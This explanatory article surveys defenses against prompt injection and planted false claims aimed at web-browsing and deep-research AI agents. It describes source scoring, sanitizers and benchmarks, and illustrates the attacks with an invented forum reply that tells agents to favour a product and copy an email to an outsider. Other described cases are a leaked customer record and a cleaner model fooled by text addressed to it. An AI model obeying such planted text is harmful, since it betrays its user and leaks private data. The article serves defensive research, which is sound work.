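# Where to Catch Untrusted Web Content in a Multi-Stage AI Agent Pipeline

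## How a web page travels through an agent, and how defenses are measured

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. Many agents can search the web. A deep-research agent plans searches, reads many pages over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Other agents also act on what they have read, for example by filling in a form or sending a message. Either way, strangers wrote most of the text that passes through the model. Some of it is user-generated content (UGC), meaning forum threads, wikis and other pages that the public can edit or add to.

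People sometimes plant text on such pages to change what an agent does or reports. In indirect prompt injection, the text contains instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. In instruction-free manipulation, the text contains no instructions but changes the agent's conclusions through false or slanted claims. A defense that works well against indirect prompt injection can be useless against instruction-free manipulation.

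In an invented example, a user asks an agent to compare portable power stations (big batteries with wall sockets) and email the comparison to her brother. The agent reads 20 pages, and only one contains planted text. That page is a camping-forum thread where someone selling a mediocre unit called the Corvane 1200 has added a reply. In the command version of the page, the reply includes a sentence telling AI agents to rank the Corvane first and copy the email to an outside address. In the claim version, the reply only makes two false claims, which a careful human reader might also believe: that the Corvane ran a fridge for 30 hours, and that the maker of its main rival has recalled that model over fires.

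### One sequence of tokens

The command version can work because of how text enters a language model. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the forum thread into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Labels in the sequence mark where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, but nothing enforces these labels, and the model has only learned to give them some weight.

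Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside one "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never go away entirely (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). Decades earlier, people could control the telephone network by whistling into a phone, until a redesign moved the control commands to a separate channel from the voices (*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier on Security, 2024).

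Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the intuition into a theorem. A word such as "write" becomes the same list of numbers whether the developer or a web page supplied it. Now imagine somebody who sees only the model's internal numbers and must guess whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If the odds are even beforehand, the best possible guesser is wrong at a rate of

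½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser still errs once in a hundred. Everything hangs on TV staying below 1. For raw tokens that follows from the shared vocabulary; deeper in the model, where context has altered the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume it. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for models of this design and leaves open how small the error can get. It also exempts systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, for instance by letting a program outside the model decide which tool calls may run.

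In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages with different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then gave the models text that had one label but was written in the style of another. The classifiers mostly classified this text by its style, so tool output written like a user's request was classified as a user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

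None of this explains the claim version. An agent comparing batteries has to let the pages' content influence its answer, and the security condition that Pant and colleagues define explicitly allows this. Even a model that could distinguish data from instructions perfectly would treat the Corvane's 30 hours as data and use the figure in its answer.

### From search result to sent email

The agent sends a query to a search engine, which returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) followed pages through three open research systems. A typical snippet was about 25 words long, and two of the systems, STORM and Co-STORM, usually took in the whole snippet. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that all three systems send, so by default they get only the snippet from a Reddit thread,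 and planted words can reach the model from a page the agent could not open.

When a fetch succeeds, ordinary software extracts the text and discards menus, scripts and layout. White text on a white background, which no person would notice on the page, can come out looking like any other text.

The agent then selects part of the text, because 20 full pages are often too much to use. Co-STORM cuts the merged text to 1,000 words per turn of its research dialogue, and STORM has a limit of 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three most similar to each section of the report. This step may drop a planted reply at the bottom of a long thread, even without a defense.

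The remaining content goes into notes. In Anthropic's Research feature, several subagents search in parallel and condense what they find for a lead agent, according to the company's description, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. This saves the lead agent a lot of reading, but the condensed notes can omit where a claim came from. The lead agent may read that the Corvane ran a fridge for 30 hours without seeing that the source was one anonymous reply.

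The notes shape the next round of queries, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as a point of attack in its own right. After reading the claim version, the agent might well search for the rival's recall, a question the seller planted. Outgoing queries can also leak private information, since the search provider sees them. Finally, the model writes the comparison from its notes and either delivers a report or calls a tool, here the one that sends email.

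Five kinds of defense act along this route.

| Defense | Where it acts | What it would do with the forum thread |
|---|---|---|
| Source reputation scoring | At the search result, before anything judges the text | Rank the forum lower, give it less weight or block it |
| Input sanitization | After extraction, before the model reads the text | Keep the thread and remove or rewrite the sentence addressed to agents |
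| Retrieval-time filtering | After the fetch, on whole pages or selected passages | Classify the thread and discard it if it looks suspect |
| Synthesis-time isolation | During notes, follow-up queries and synthesis | Limit how far the thread can influence other text, plans or actions |
| Output auditing | Before the report goes out or the action runs | Check the email's recipient, and the ranking against its sources |

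Sanitization and filtering both inspect fetched text at nearly the same moment, but a sanitizer removes suspect passages and keeps the rest of the page, while a filter discards the whole page. If a forum thread holds forty useful replies and one planted sentence, a good sanitizer keeps the forty replies, and a mistaken deletion loses only a sentence or two. However, the model still reads anything the sanitizer misses. A filter lets nothing through from a page it discards, so a mistake loses all the useful content too. If the planted sentence makes a claim instead of giving an instruction, a sanitizer that looks for instructions finds nothing to remove, and a filter would need a reason other than the presence of a command to flag it.

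### Agents that act and agents that report

An agent that acts can do harm by sending money, deleting a file, or copying a private message to a stranger. David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The last chance to stop the harm comes just before the tool call runs, and it is a fairly good chance because a program can inspect the call's arguments. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a defense as a check at this point that either releases or blocks each proposed action that would change something. In the command version, the email has an extra recipient whom the user never named.

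A compromised report does harm when a reader believes it. No single step in writing it is forbidden, so the last automatic check is on the finished text. After that, only the reader can catch the problem, and checking the source may not help her, because the forum thread really does contain the sentence the report attributes to it.

The power-station agent does both jobs. In the claim version, it sends the email the user asked for to the brother she named, but the email contains a bad recommendation. A check on the action alone would correctly allow the email.

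### What the numbers count

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Miss rate is the share of malicious items that a defense lets through. The two can differ a good deal because an agent may read a planted command and ignore it. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defense for web agents, reports attack success separately from the share of attacks that the defense itself neutralized. The defense neutralized 93.1% of attacks, and the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. In roughly 6% of attacks, then, the defense missed the attack but the agent did not go along with it, though a different model behind the same defense might have.

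A defense's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A filter that removes one of the 19 clean pages has a rate of about 5% on that run. Weng and colleagues instead count tasks. Their refusal rate is the share of attack-free tasks in which the defense blocks at least one proposed action. A defense that inspects many actions per task can have a low false-positive rate per action and still disrupt a large share of tasks.

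Utility is how well the agent completes its legitimate task with the defense in place. The security figures mean little without it, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Weng and colleagues combine the two as (1 − attack success rate) × utility on attack-free tasks, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which event a study counts. Zhang and colleagues planted a bare recommendation for a made-up product or service, then recorded separately whether the agent received the altered text, whether its report cited the page and whether the report named the product. When they altered one search snippet per topic, Co-STORM received the text in 60.6% of runs and cited the page in all of those. It named the product in 30.7% of all runs, about half of those in which it received the text. A citation or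 mention doesn't show that the planted text changed the outcome. The power-station report could cite the forum thread for a remark about fan noise and leave out the Corvane, or it could include the Corvane and rank it last. Measuring whether the planted reply changed the ranking requires running the same task without it and comparing the results.

### AgentDojo, WASP and attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of two test environments that recur in studies of these defenses. It simulates four workplaces (office software, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks, and pairs the tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. The planted text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Fixed code then inspects the environment to see whether, for example, money moved, because a language model acting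 as judge might fall for the same injection. AgentDojo reports utility without attacks, utility under attack, and how often the attacker's specific goal is achieved. The benchmark has since grown, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses 949 pairs. All of AgentDojo's attacks are commands, so a low attack success rate on it is no evidence about how well a defense handles planted claims.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a setting closer to the open web, using working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker can post issues, posts and comments as any member could, but cannot change the rest of the page. Depending on the model, agents left the user's task and started on the attacker's between 16% and 86% of the time (intermediate success), and finished the attacker's task between 0% and 17% of the time (end-to-end success). Evtimov and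 colleagues called this "security by incompetence", which is a poor defense to rely on as agents improve. AgentDojo partly guards against mistaking incompetence for security by also giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user task, to see whether it can do it at all (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

Both environments shipped with fixed attacks, which were written in advance and identical for every defense. An adaptive attack is designed with some knowledge of the defense, even if only whether earlier attempts worked, and it can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses that rearrange or mark up the prompt. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt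 Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On one small open model, the strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Across eight web agents, *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found success rates of only 15.2% for fixed attacks and 20.4% for adaptive ones, but its attacker was limited to a predefined space of attacks and adapted to the agents themselves, which had no added defenses.

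Fixed tests now mostly fail to distinguish between strong systems. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes WASP's attacks as too weak to stress a defense, and instead uses a script that carries out the attacker's steps directly, as if the agent were already compromised. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models have saturated AgentDojo, WASP and similar benchmarks since fall 2025. In its experiment, an adaptive attacker made of cooperating AI agents still succeeded against the most robust models tested, and did better as the attacking model improved. The attacker's goals were arbitrary, mostly harmless tool calls. The Gemini models ran without the protections Google places around them, so the result reflects only the models' own resistance.

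## Scoring and blocking sources before their pages are read

The earliest place to stop the camping-forum thread is the list of search results, where source reputation scoring rates it by its publisher alone. The command version and the claim version get the same score, and rewording the planted reply doesn't help the seller. The seller has to get the words onto a site the agent trusts, so the value of the defense depends on how hard that is.

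A program that blocks the forum has to drop the whole search entry, since the snippet alone can carry the planted words.

### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist names the only sites an agent may use, and a blocklist names sites it may not use. Developers can set either one on Anthropic's search tool, but a request with both returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Anthropic documented in 2025 that an organization can also set a list for all its requests, and that a single request may narrow that list but not widen it. OpenAI's *Web search* describes an allowlist of up to 100 domains for agents built on OpenAI's models, with no filter by default. OpenAI explains that people using deep research in ChatGPT can restrict it to sites they choose, or have it prioritize those sites while still searching the whole web. Prioritizing sites doesn't block any others, so deep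 research could still retrieve the forum thread.

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an allowlist or blocklist entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. A developer who allows xfinity.com, the site of Comcast's internet service, therefore also allows forums.xfinity.com, where customers post. The two kinds of list cannot be combined, so the developer cannot also block the forum and has to list the trusted subdomains one by one. The search tool accepts entries with paths, such as example.com/blog, but the fetch tool checks only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches anything there. Blocking example.com/blog therefore keeps that section out of the search results but does not stop the agent from fetching it.

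The filters may not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the listed sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone else tried to reproduce this and could not, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs. This is weak evidence of a fault, but logging the sources is an easy way to check for it.

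Allowlists suit jobs with a known set of good sources. An agent that answers questions about Python can work well with little besides python.org. Allowlists suit the power station task less well, because nobody knows in advance who has recorded how long one can run a fridge.

### Authority scores computed from links

Somebody has to write a list of sites, and the list can only admit or exclude each one. Search engines avoided both problems by scoring pages. PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests how well language models recognize authoritative sources, using PageRank scores from 0 to 9 for 10,000 web domains as its answer key.

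Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, adapted PageRank for systems that read reports about hackers. Such reports seldom cite one another, so a language model infers the missing links. It compares two documents on similar subjects, and if the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one, the system adds a link from the later to the earlier, with a weight w between 0 and 1. Each document i then receives an authority score:

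authority(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σⱼ authority(j) × w(j→i) / (sum of the weights of all j's links)

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the sum runs over every document j that links to i. Each document passes on most of its authority to the documents it links to, in proportion to the weights. Every document also gets an equal share of 0.15/n, which is all the authority a document with no incoming links has.

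Once a document passes a set age, it loses one percent of its original score each month. The system then adds the average score of the author's earlier documents and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. When a question comes in, the system picks the passages most similar to it, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest scores. Selecting for relevance first prevents a famous document on some other subject from crowding out a useful one. The system also gives the model the scores and instructs it to prefer passages with high ones.

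On a public set of questions with one to five false documents planted for each, the scores raised accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. That set had no dates or authors, so the links alone produced the gain. Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about hacking groups on a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten planted passages per question, and the system answered four correctly. When asked which country the group Cozy Bear belongs to, it relied on a Wikipedia excerpt that scored 0.92, while the best planted passage scored 0.31. For the fifth question, the search returned only planted passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer. In another test, an attacker published a blog post in advance that called a malicious web domain harmless. The model repeated this claim without the scores, but answered that it did not know when they were used.

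"I don't know" is a good answer there. But Jia and colleagues call their cases illustrative, and they assume that the attacker is unaware of the scores, which is a strong assumption given how link scores have fared on the web. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) describes what happened to HITS, a scoring method from 1999. HITS rated a page highly as a "hub" if it linked to authoritative pages, which any page can do, and then gave authority to whatever else the hub linked to. Spammers could therefore create authority easily, and by 2007 the method was unusable.

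Inferred links may be even easier to exploit, because the attacker does not need to create a link. A series of planted posts, each continuing the one before, could raise the score of the first. Jia and colleagues leave this kind of authority farming to future work. They also noticed that the model sometimes linked clean documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained true statements. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* describes a score that spammers cannot raise, but it gives rank only to sites already known to be trustworthy, so it is again an allowlist.

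### Ratings of how easily outsiders can add text

A more direct approach is to rate a site by how hard it would be for a stranger to publish there. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, call this the content-injection barrier. It is low for personal blogs and for sites that only require registration, such as Reddit and X. It is medium for news media and companies, which have editors but also interests of their own, and high for universities and governments. The official site of the question's subject is a separate category. Two AI models with web search classify each publisher from the page's address and the domain's registration record, and people decide when the models disagree. Clever wording is less likely to improve a page's rating, because the rating doesn't depend on the page's text alone.

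Mochizuki and colleagues applied the ratings to 4,200 answers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with web search gave about political parties in the United States and Japan. Low-barrier sites supplied 7.2% of OpenAI's citations on the Japanese questions and 30.9% of Gemini's on the American ones. The answers tended to follow these pages less closely than they followed official party sites. The study ran no attacks, so the shares measure how exposed the systems were but not how often a planted claim would have got through.

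As a defense, such a rating could be used to lower a page's weight instead of excluding the page. But the rating is crude: peer-reviewed articles get the same rating as unreviewed preprints, and all newspapers get the same rating as each other. It also measures who can publish in a source, not whether the text is true. For example, one heavily cited academic source in the American answers was the American Presidency Project, a university archive. A stranger would find it very hard to plant text there, but the archive holds politicians' speeches, which can contain false claims.

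The power stations raise the same difficulty. The Corvane manufacturer's site would presumably get a medium rating, above the camping forum, although the manufacturer has at least as much reason to exaggerate the battery life. Mochizuki and colleagues write that answers about products should draw on other people's reviews as well as the official site. Many of those reviews are on sites with a low barrier.

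### Thirteen words on one page

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of one writable page in their May 2026 study, which also traced pages through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They asked each system 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a Comcast contract. Most of the questions were rephrasings of a few originals. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

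Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were user-generated content (UGC). In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one of these pages for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson is the better vacuum cleaner. An attacker can therefore reach many users through one page without knowing exactly what they will ask. The page also already ranks well in search, so the attacker does not have to outrank other sites. Luo and colleagues rank the ability to edit such pages one level above the ability to publish a page of one's own.

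For each system and topic, Zhang and colleagues picked the UGC page that the system retrieved most often. Their software then intercepted the search results and added the made-up recommendation, about 13 words long, to that page's snippet, so they put nothing false on the live web.

| Share of runs in which | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
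| The report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| The report mentioned the promoted item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report mentioned it, counting only runs that received the altered text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38 to 51%, comes from the last row. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the text, but according to the detailed results, it is the share that mentioned the item, counting only runs where the altered text arrived. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22 to 37% of the time, which is still high for 13 words of text.

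Thirteen words are about half the length of a typical snippet, but planted text also influenced reports when it was a much smaller share of the retrieved content. In a second experiment, the systems received entire Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up at most 3.9% of everything retrieved, and the promoted item appeared in 30 to 53% of the reports whose agents had received it.

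The results depended heavily on the topic. When STORM received the altered text, it always mentioned the invented roadside-assistance company but never the invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treats an unfamiliar towing service as ordinary but an unfamiliar coin as dubious. For weight-loss supplements, no system received the altered text, because hardly any UGC page recurred.

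Later evidence showed that this last result was not reassuring. After press coverage of a draft of the study, a Reddit community devoted to medical supplements recognized that it was already a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 questions, and its reports named a nonexistent compound for 46 of those, or 10% of all the questions.

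The study examined only the citations of commercial products, because attacking them would have required publishing false text on the live web. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated content, while OpenAI Deep Research took three of its 748. OpenAI may be keeping these sites out of the search, or its agent may read them and cite something else, which would be less reassuring. Stronger models may also be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini. The experiment tested three open systems with a weak model, so its rates shouldn't be applied to the products most people use.

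### What blocking the forums cost

The obvious remedy is to block user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues did this for Co-STORM with a blocklist of eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Every altered page was on one of these platforms, so the blocklist necessarily stops the attack, but it could also affect reports when no page has been altered. Over the 176 questions, the average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because Co-STORM did not search for replacements. Reports became slightly shorter, from 547 to 514 words. The quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

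A drop of 0.04 points is weak support for the abstract's conclusion that blocking degrades the reports, particularly as the study gives no margin of error. Zhang and colleagues respond that their metrics are too blunt. A small language model produces the score by grading coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the score mainly reflects how well GPT-4o-mini writes. The variety measure does not fully capture what is distinctive about forum posts, such as first-person anecdotes.

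This criticism of the metrics is fair, but a score that cannot detect a loss is not evidence that one occurred. The score could miss an improvement just as easily, since none of the four criteria measures accuracy and a report that recommends a nonexistent restaurant might get full marks. There is also some reason to take the small drop at face value, because the study chose topics where community advice can be useful. If blocking does serious damage anywhere, it should show up in these questions.

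A better test would give both versions of the Comcast report to people who have tried to cancel Comcast. Until someone runs it, blocking seems to do little harm to reports on questions that official sources answer well. For questions where other people's experience is most of the evidence, the harm is unknown and could be substantial. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, nearly a quarter of them UGC, so blocking UGC leaves it with fewer sources than Co-STORM.

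The eight platforms are also only some of the sites where users can post. The study's example clean reports cite Comcast's customer forum and Yelp, neither of which is on the blocklist. The invented camping forum wouldn't be on it either. Extending the list to every site with a comment box would remove much more than two sources per question, and nobody has measured how that would affect a report.

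### Checking the text or the report instead

If blocking is too blunt, the agent could keep forum pages and look for signs of tampering. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that needs little compute and relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words optimized by an algorithm, which have very high perplexity. The researchers used three detectors of this general type to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones of similar length.

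The best detector scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text tended to be less surprising than real forum posts because a language model had written it, so a filter that discards surprising text would remove the real customers' posts and keep the advertisement. Reversing the filter to discard the least surprising text would not make it reliable. At 0.675, a planted snippet would look less surprising than a randomly chosen clean one only about two times in three, and the filter would also penalize people who write well.

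Asking a language model to judge each snippet might work better. Zhang and colleagues calculated that judging only UGC would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, which is quite manageable, and that judging every search result would add 33 to 61%. They did not measure accuracy, so it remains unclear whether a model can handle the harder task of telling a planted recommendation from an enthusiastic customer's.

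In the third test, Zhang and colleagues compared the finished report from each successful attack with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the system. Clean reports on different questions within the same topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80, so a poisoned report looks normal by this measure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because reports on different questions should differ more than reports on the same one. Repeated clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline, but the study does not report any. The practical conclusion probably still holds. One added sentence hardly changes the overall similarity of a 500-word report, even if that sentence recommends a restaurant that does not exist. A check that compared only the names of recommended products might detect the change, but it would also flag ordinary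 variation between runs. An agent in real use also has no clean report to compare with, unless it repeats the research without the suspect sources.

### When a good address carries bad text

All of these methods assume that text from a reputable address is trustworthy. Pages that the public can edit are the clearest exception. Wikipedia was the top-scoring source in two of the five questions about hacking groups that Jia and colleagues tested, but it is also one of the eight platforms that Zhang and colleagues blocked. Both choices are reasonable, since Wikipedia is usually right but anyone can edit it. However, a single score for the whole site doesn't distinguish well-checked articles from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues recount that one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, which went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

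A score for a whole domain has the same weakness on Reddit, where a planted reply gets the same score as the rest of the site. Scoring individual pages helps only a little, because attackers have the most reason to target popular threads, which also tend to score well.

Sites that outsiders aren't supposed to edit can also carry planted text if someone breaks in. A page planted on a university's web server benefits from the university's reputation, and an allowlist lets it through. Zhang and colleagues say their blocklist would miss compromised sites, but they did not test one. Reputation still helps, since breaking into a university's server is much harder than replying to a thread. But it doesn't guarantee that a page is safe, so an agent that can send email needs another check after this one.

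A high search ranking is even weaker evidence that a source can be trusted. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes a hypothetical attacker who sets up a website that ranks highly for a relevant query and hides instructions in it. The agent has access to customer records and leaks one of them. The search engine ranked the page highly because it matched the query, and nobody had vetted it.

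The AuthRank formula can also score new, honest sites too low. A first report by an unknown author starts near the bottom because nothing links to it and the author has no earlier work to raise its score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the property that lowers the scores of planted documents also causes this error. They call it a real drawback in their field, where the first report of a new threat is often the most important one, but they did not measure how often it happens.

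Suppose a hobbyist starts a blog, runs a fridge off the Corvane 1200 until the battery dies, and reports that it lasted 11 hours. This is the best evidence on the web against the planted claim of 30 hours. A link-based score would put the new blog near the bottom, and a content-injection rating would put it in the same low category as the forum thread. An agent that relied on either score could discard the blog's evidence along with the false claim.

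## Cleaning page text before the model reads it

If the camping-forum thread gets past any check on its source, the next defense is input sanitization. The simplest sanitizers follow fixed rules and use no AI model.

### Keeping only what a person would see

Ordinary text extractors pass on hidden text because they skip the page's separate style rules. These rules determine how each part of the page looks and can make text invisible. A browser applies them when it draws the page.

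A stricter cleaner loads the page in a real browser and keeps only the text that would appear on the screen. It also removes comments in the page's source code, metadata such as descriptions for search engines, and invisible characters. Because these rules are fixed, an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get an exception.

Cleaning slows fetching and loses some content. Websites attach written descriptions to images for blind readers, which sighted readers never see. If a battery test presents its run times in a chart, the description may be the only text containing the numbers. Product pages often keep prices and specifications in metadata, and many help pages hide each answer until a visitor clicks the question. Even invisible characters can matter, since Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters from joining. A developer can exempt image descriptions from cleaning, but then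 text planted in a description can reach the model without ordinary visitors noticing it.

Strict cleaning does little to remove the sentence planted on the camping forum. The seller can post a reply but probably can't alter the page's styles or metadata, so the sentence is visible to readers. Visible-text extraction mostly helps on pages that the attacker owns or has broken into. It's still worth doing, because it forces attackers to put their text where people can see and report it. A cleaner has to judge wording to catch the visible sentence.

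### Finding and deleting the instruction

Model-based cleaners look for a span of text that works as an instruction, delete or rewrite it, and pass the rest along. They differ mainly in how they find the span.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to check whether a text contains a planted instruction and, if so, copy it out. Ordinary software then searches the original text for the same words in the same order, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the match. The agent never receives the cleaning model's output, so that model can remove text but can't add any.

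*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to identify tokens that are part of an instruction to an AI system, and software then deletes those tokens. The training required no examples of attacks, because the model learned from 4,000 harmless texts in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems. A second version also learned from about 5,000 synthetic tool outputs with planted text.

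Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, did something that sounds reckless. They told a separate language model to obey whatever the page says, and then looked at which words it was obeying. This works through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, which weigh the tokens separately. The cleaner lets the model produce a single token and then scores every token k on the page:

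score(k) = the maximum, over all layers, of the average attention that the layer's heads pay to k

Averaging over all the layers would weaken the signal, because many layers show little of the planted instruction's influence. The cleaner smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case the page contains several planted instructions. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a tradeoff, because an instruction that compels a model more forcefully also draws more attention, which makes it easier to find.

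*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention, but from the agent's own model as it responds to the user. In the paper's system, Rennervate, a trained detector combines the attention weights from different heads and response tokens to decide which tokens of the page to flag. Rennervate deletes the flagged tokens and reports an attack if enough of them are consecutive. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with models offered only as an online service. PISanitizer avoids this problem by reading the attention of a separate open model.

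### How well the cleaners work

| | PromptArmor | CommandSans (second version) | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | Six sets of long texts, with Llama 3.1 8B answering |
| Cleaning model | GPT-4.1 | Tagger with 279 million parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attack success without cleaning | 54.5% | 34.7% | 27% to 100% |
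| Attack success with cleaning | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0% to 4% |
| Utility without attacks | Not reported | Rose from 69.1% to 77.3% | Unchanged |
| Added work | A large model checks each tool result | A small model checks each tool result | About 1.8 seconds per text |

The columns can't be compared directly because the tests and agents differ. Even the two AgentDojo columns use different scoring. Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks worked, while Das and colleagues ran only one attack. Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defenses across five models and six datasets.

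PromptArmor's accuracy depends heavily on which model does the cleaning. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11% and missed 16%, even after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. Without the definition, it missed 60%. An open model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly, and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. One with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors, so the cleaner doesn't need to be a frontier model.

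Text length may matter just as much. Geng and colleagues found no released code for PromptArmor, so they built their own version with GPT-4o and ran it on texts of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. A standard attack succeeded 24% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 27% to 97% without any defense. These figures come from a rival group's reimplementation, and a better prompt might have improved them. But a planted sentence is a tiny part of a long forum thread, so the near-perfect AgentDojo scores may not hold for web research.

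Cleaning can also raise utility during attacks, because the agent stops working on the attacker's task. In the PromptArmor experiment, utility under attack rose from 64% to 72%. The effect without attacks is less clear. Das and colleagues report no significant loss for CommandSans, and with GPT-4o the agent completed more tasks. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 11 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks using the first version of CommandSans and five fewer using the second. Some of these differences are surely noise between runs.

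PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from clean texts. In attacked texts, it removed 90% of the planted tokens, and about 80% of what it removed was planted. Losing a few extra words did not visibly harm summaries, but code-completion scores fell from 0.42 to between 0.35 and 0.40, presumably because a missing word does more damage to code.

### When the cleaner follows the page

A cleaning model reads the same planted text as the agent, so the text could influence it too. Das and colleagues demonstrated this by giving GPT-4 the prompt they had used to label their training data, along with a malicious email that included a sentence addressed to the cleaner. GPT-4 returned the email with nothing marked. The researchers therefore chose a tagger that can't follow instructions.

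Shi and colleagues are less worried. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 55% of the time when it was the agent, but the same model made almost no mistakes as the cleaner. A model is apparently less likely to obey instructions when its task is to look for them. However, most of the attacks in that experiment came from AgentDojo, where the planted text is written for the agent and not for a cleaner.

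Cleaners also differ in how much harm they can do when fooled. If PromptArmor is fooled, it leaves the planted sentence in place, or perhaps deletes something useful, and the agent is about as exposed as it would be without a cleaner. PISanitizer's model is supposed to be fooled, which is harmless because it produces one token that nobody uses. A cleaner that rewrites the page is riskier because the agent reads the cleaner's words. If planted text takes over the rewriting model, the attacker may be able to add new sentences to a page that the agent now treats as clean.

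### Instructions that belong on the page

Plenty of harmless text consists of instructions, such as "preheat the oven" in a recipe or, presumably, "charge the battery fully before first use" in the Corvane's manual. If the user later asks how to set up her new power station, a cleaner that removes every command would delete the answer.

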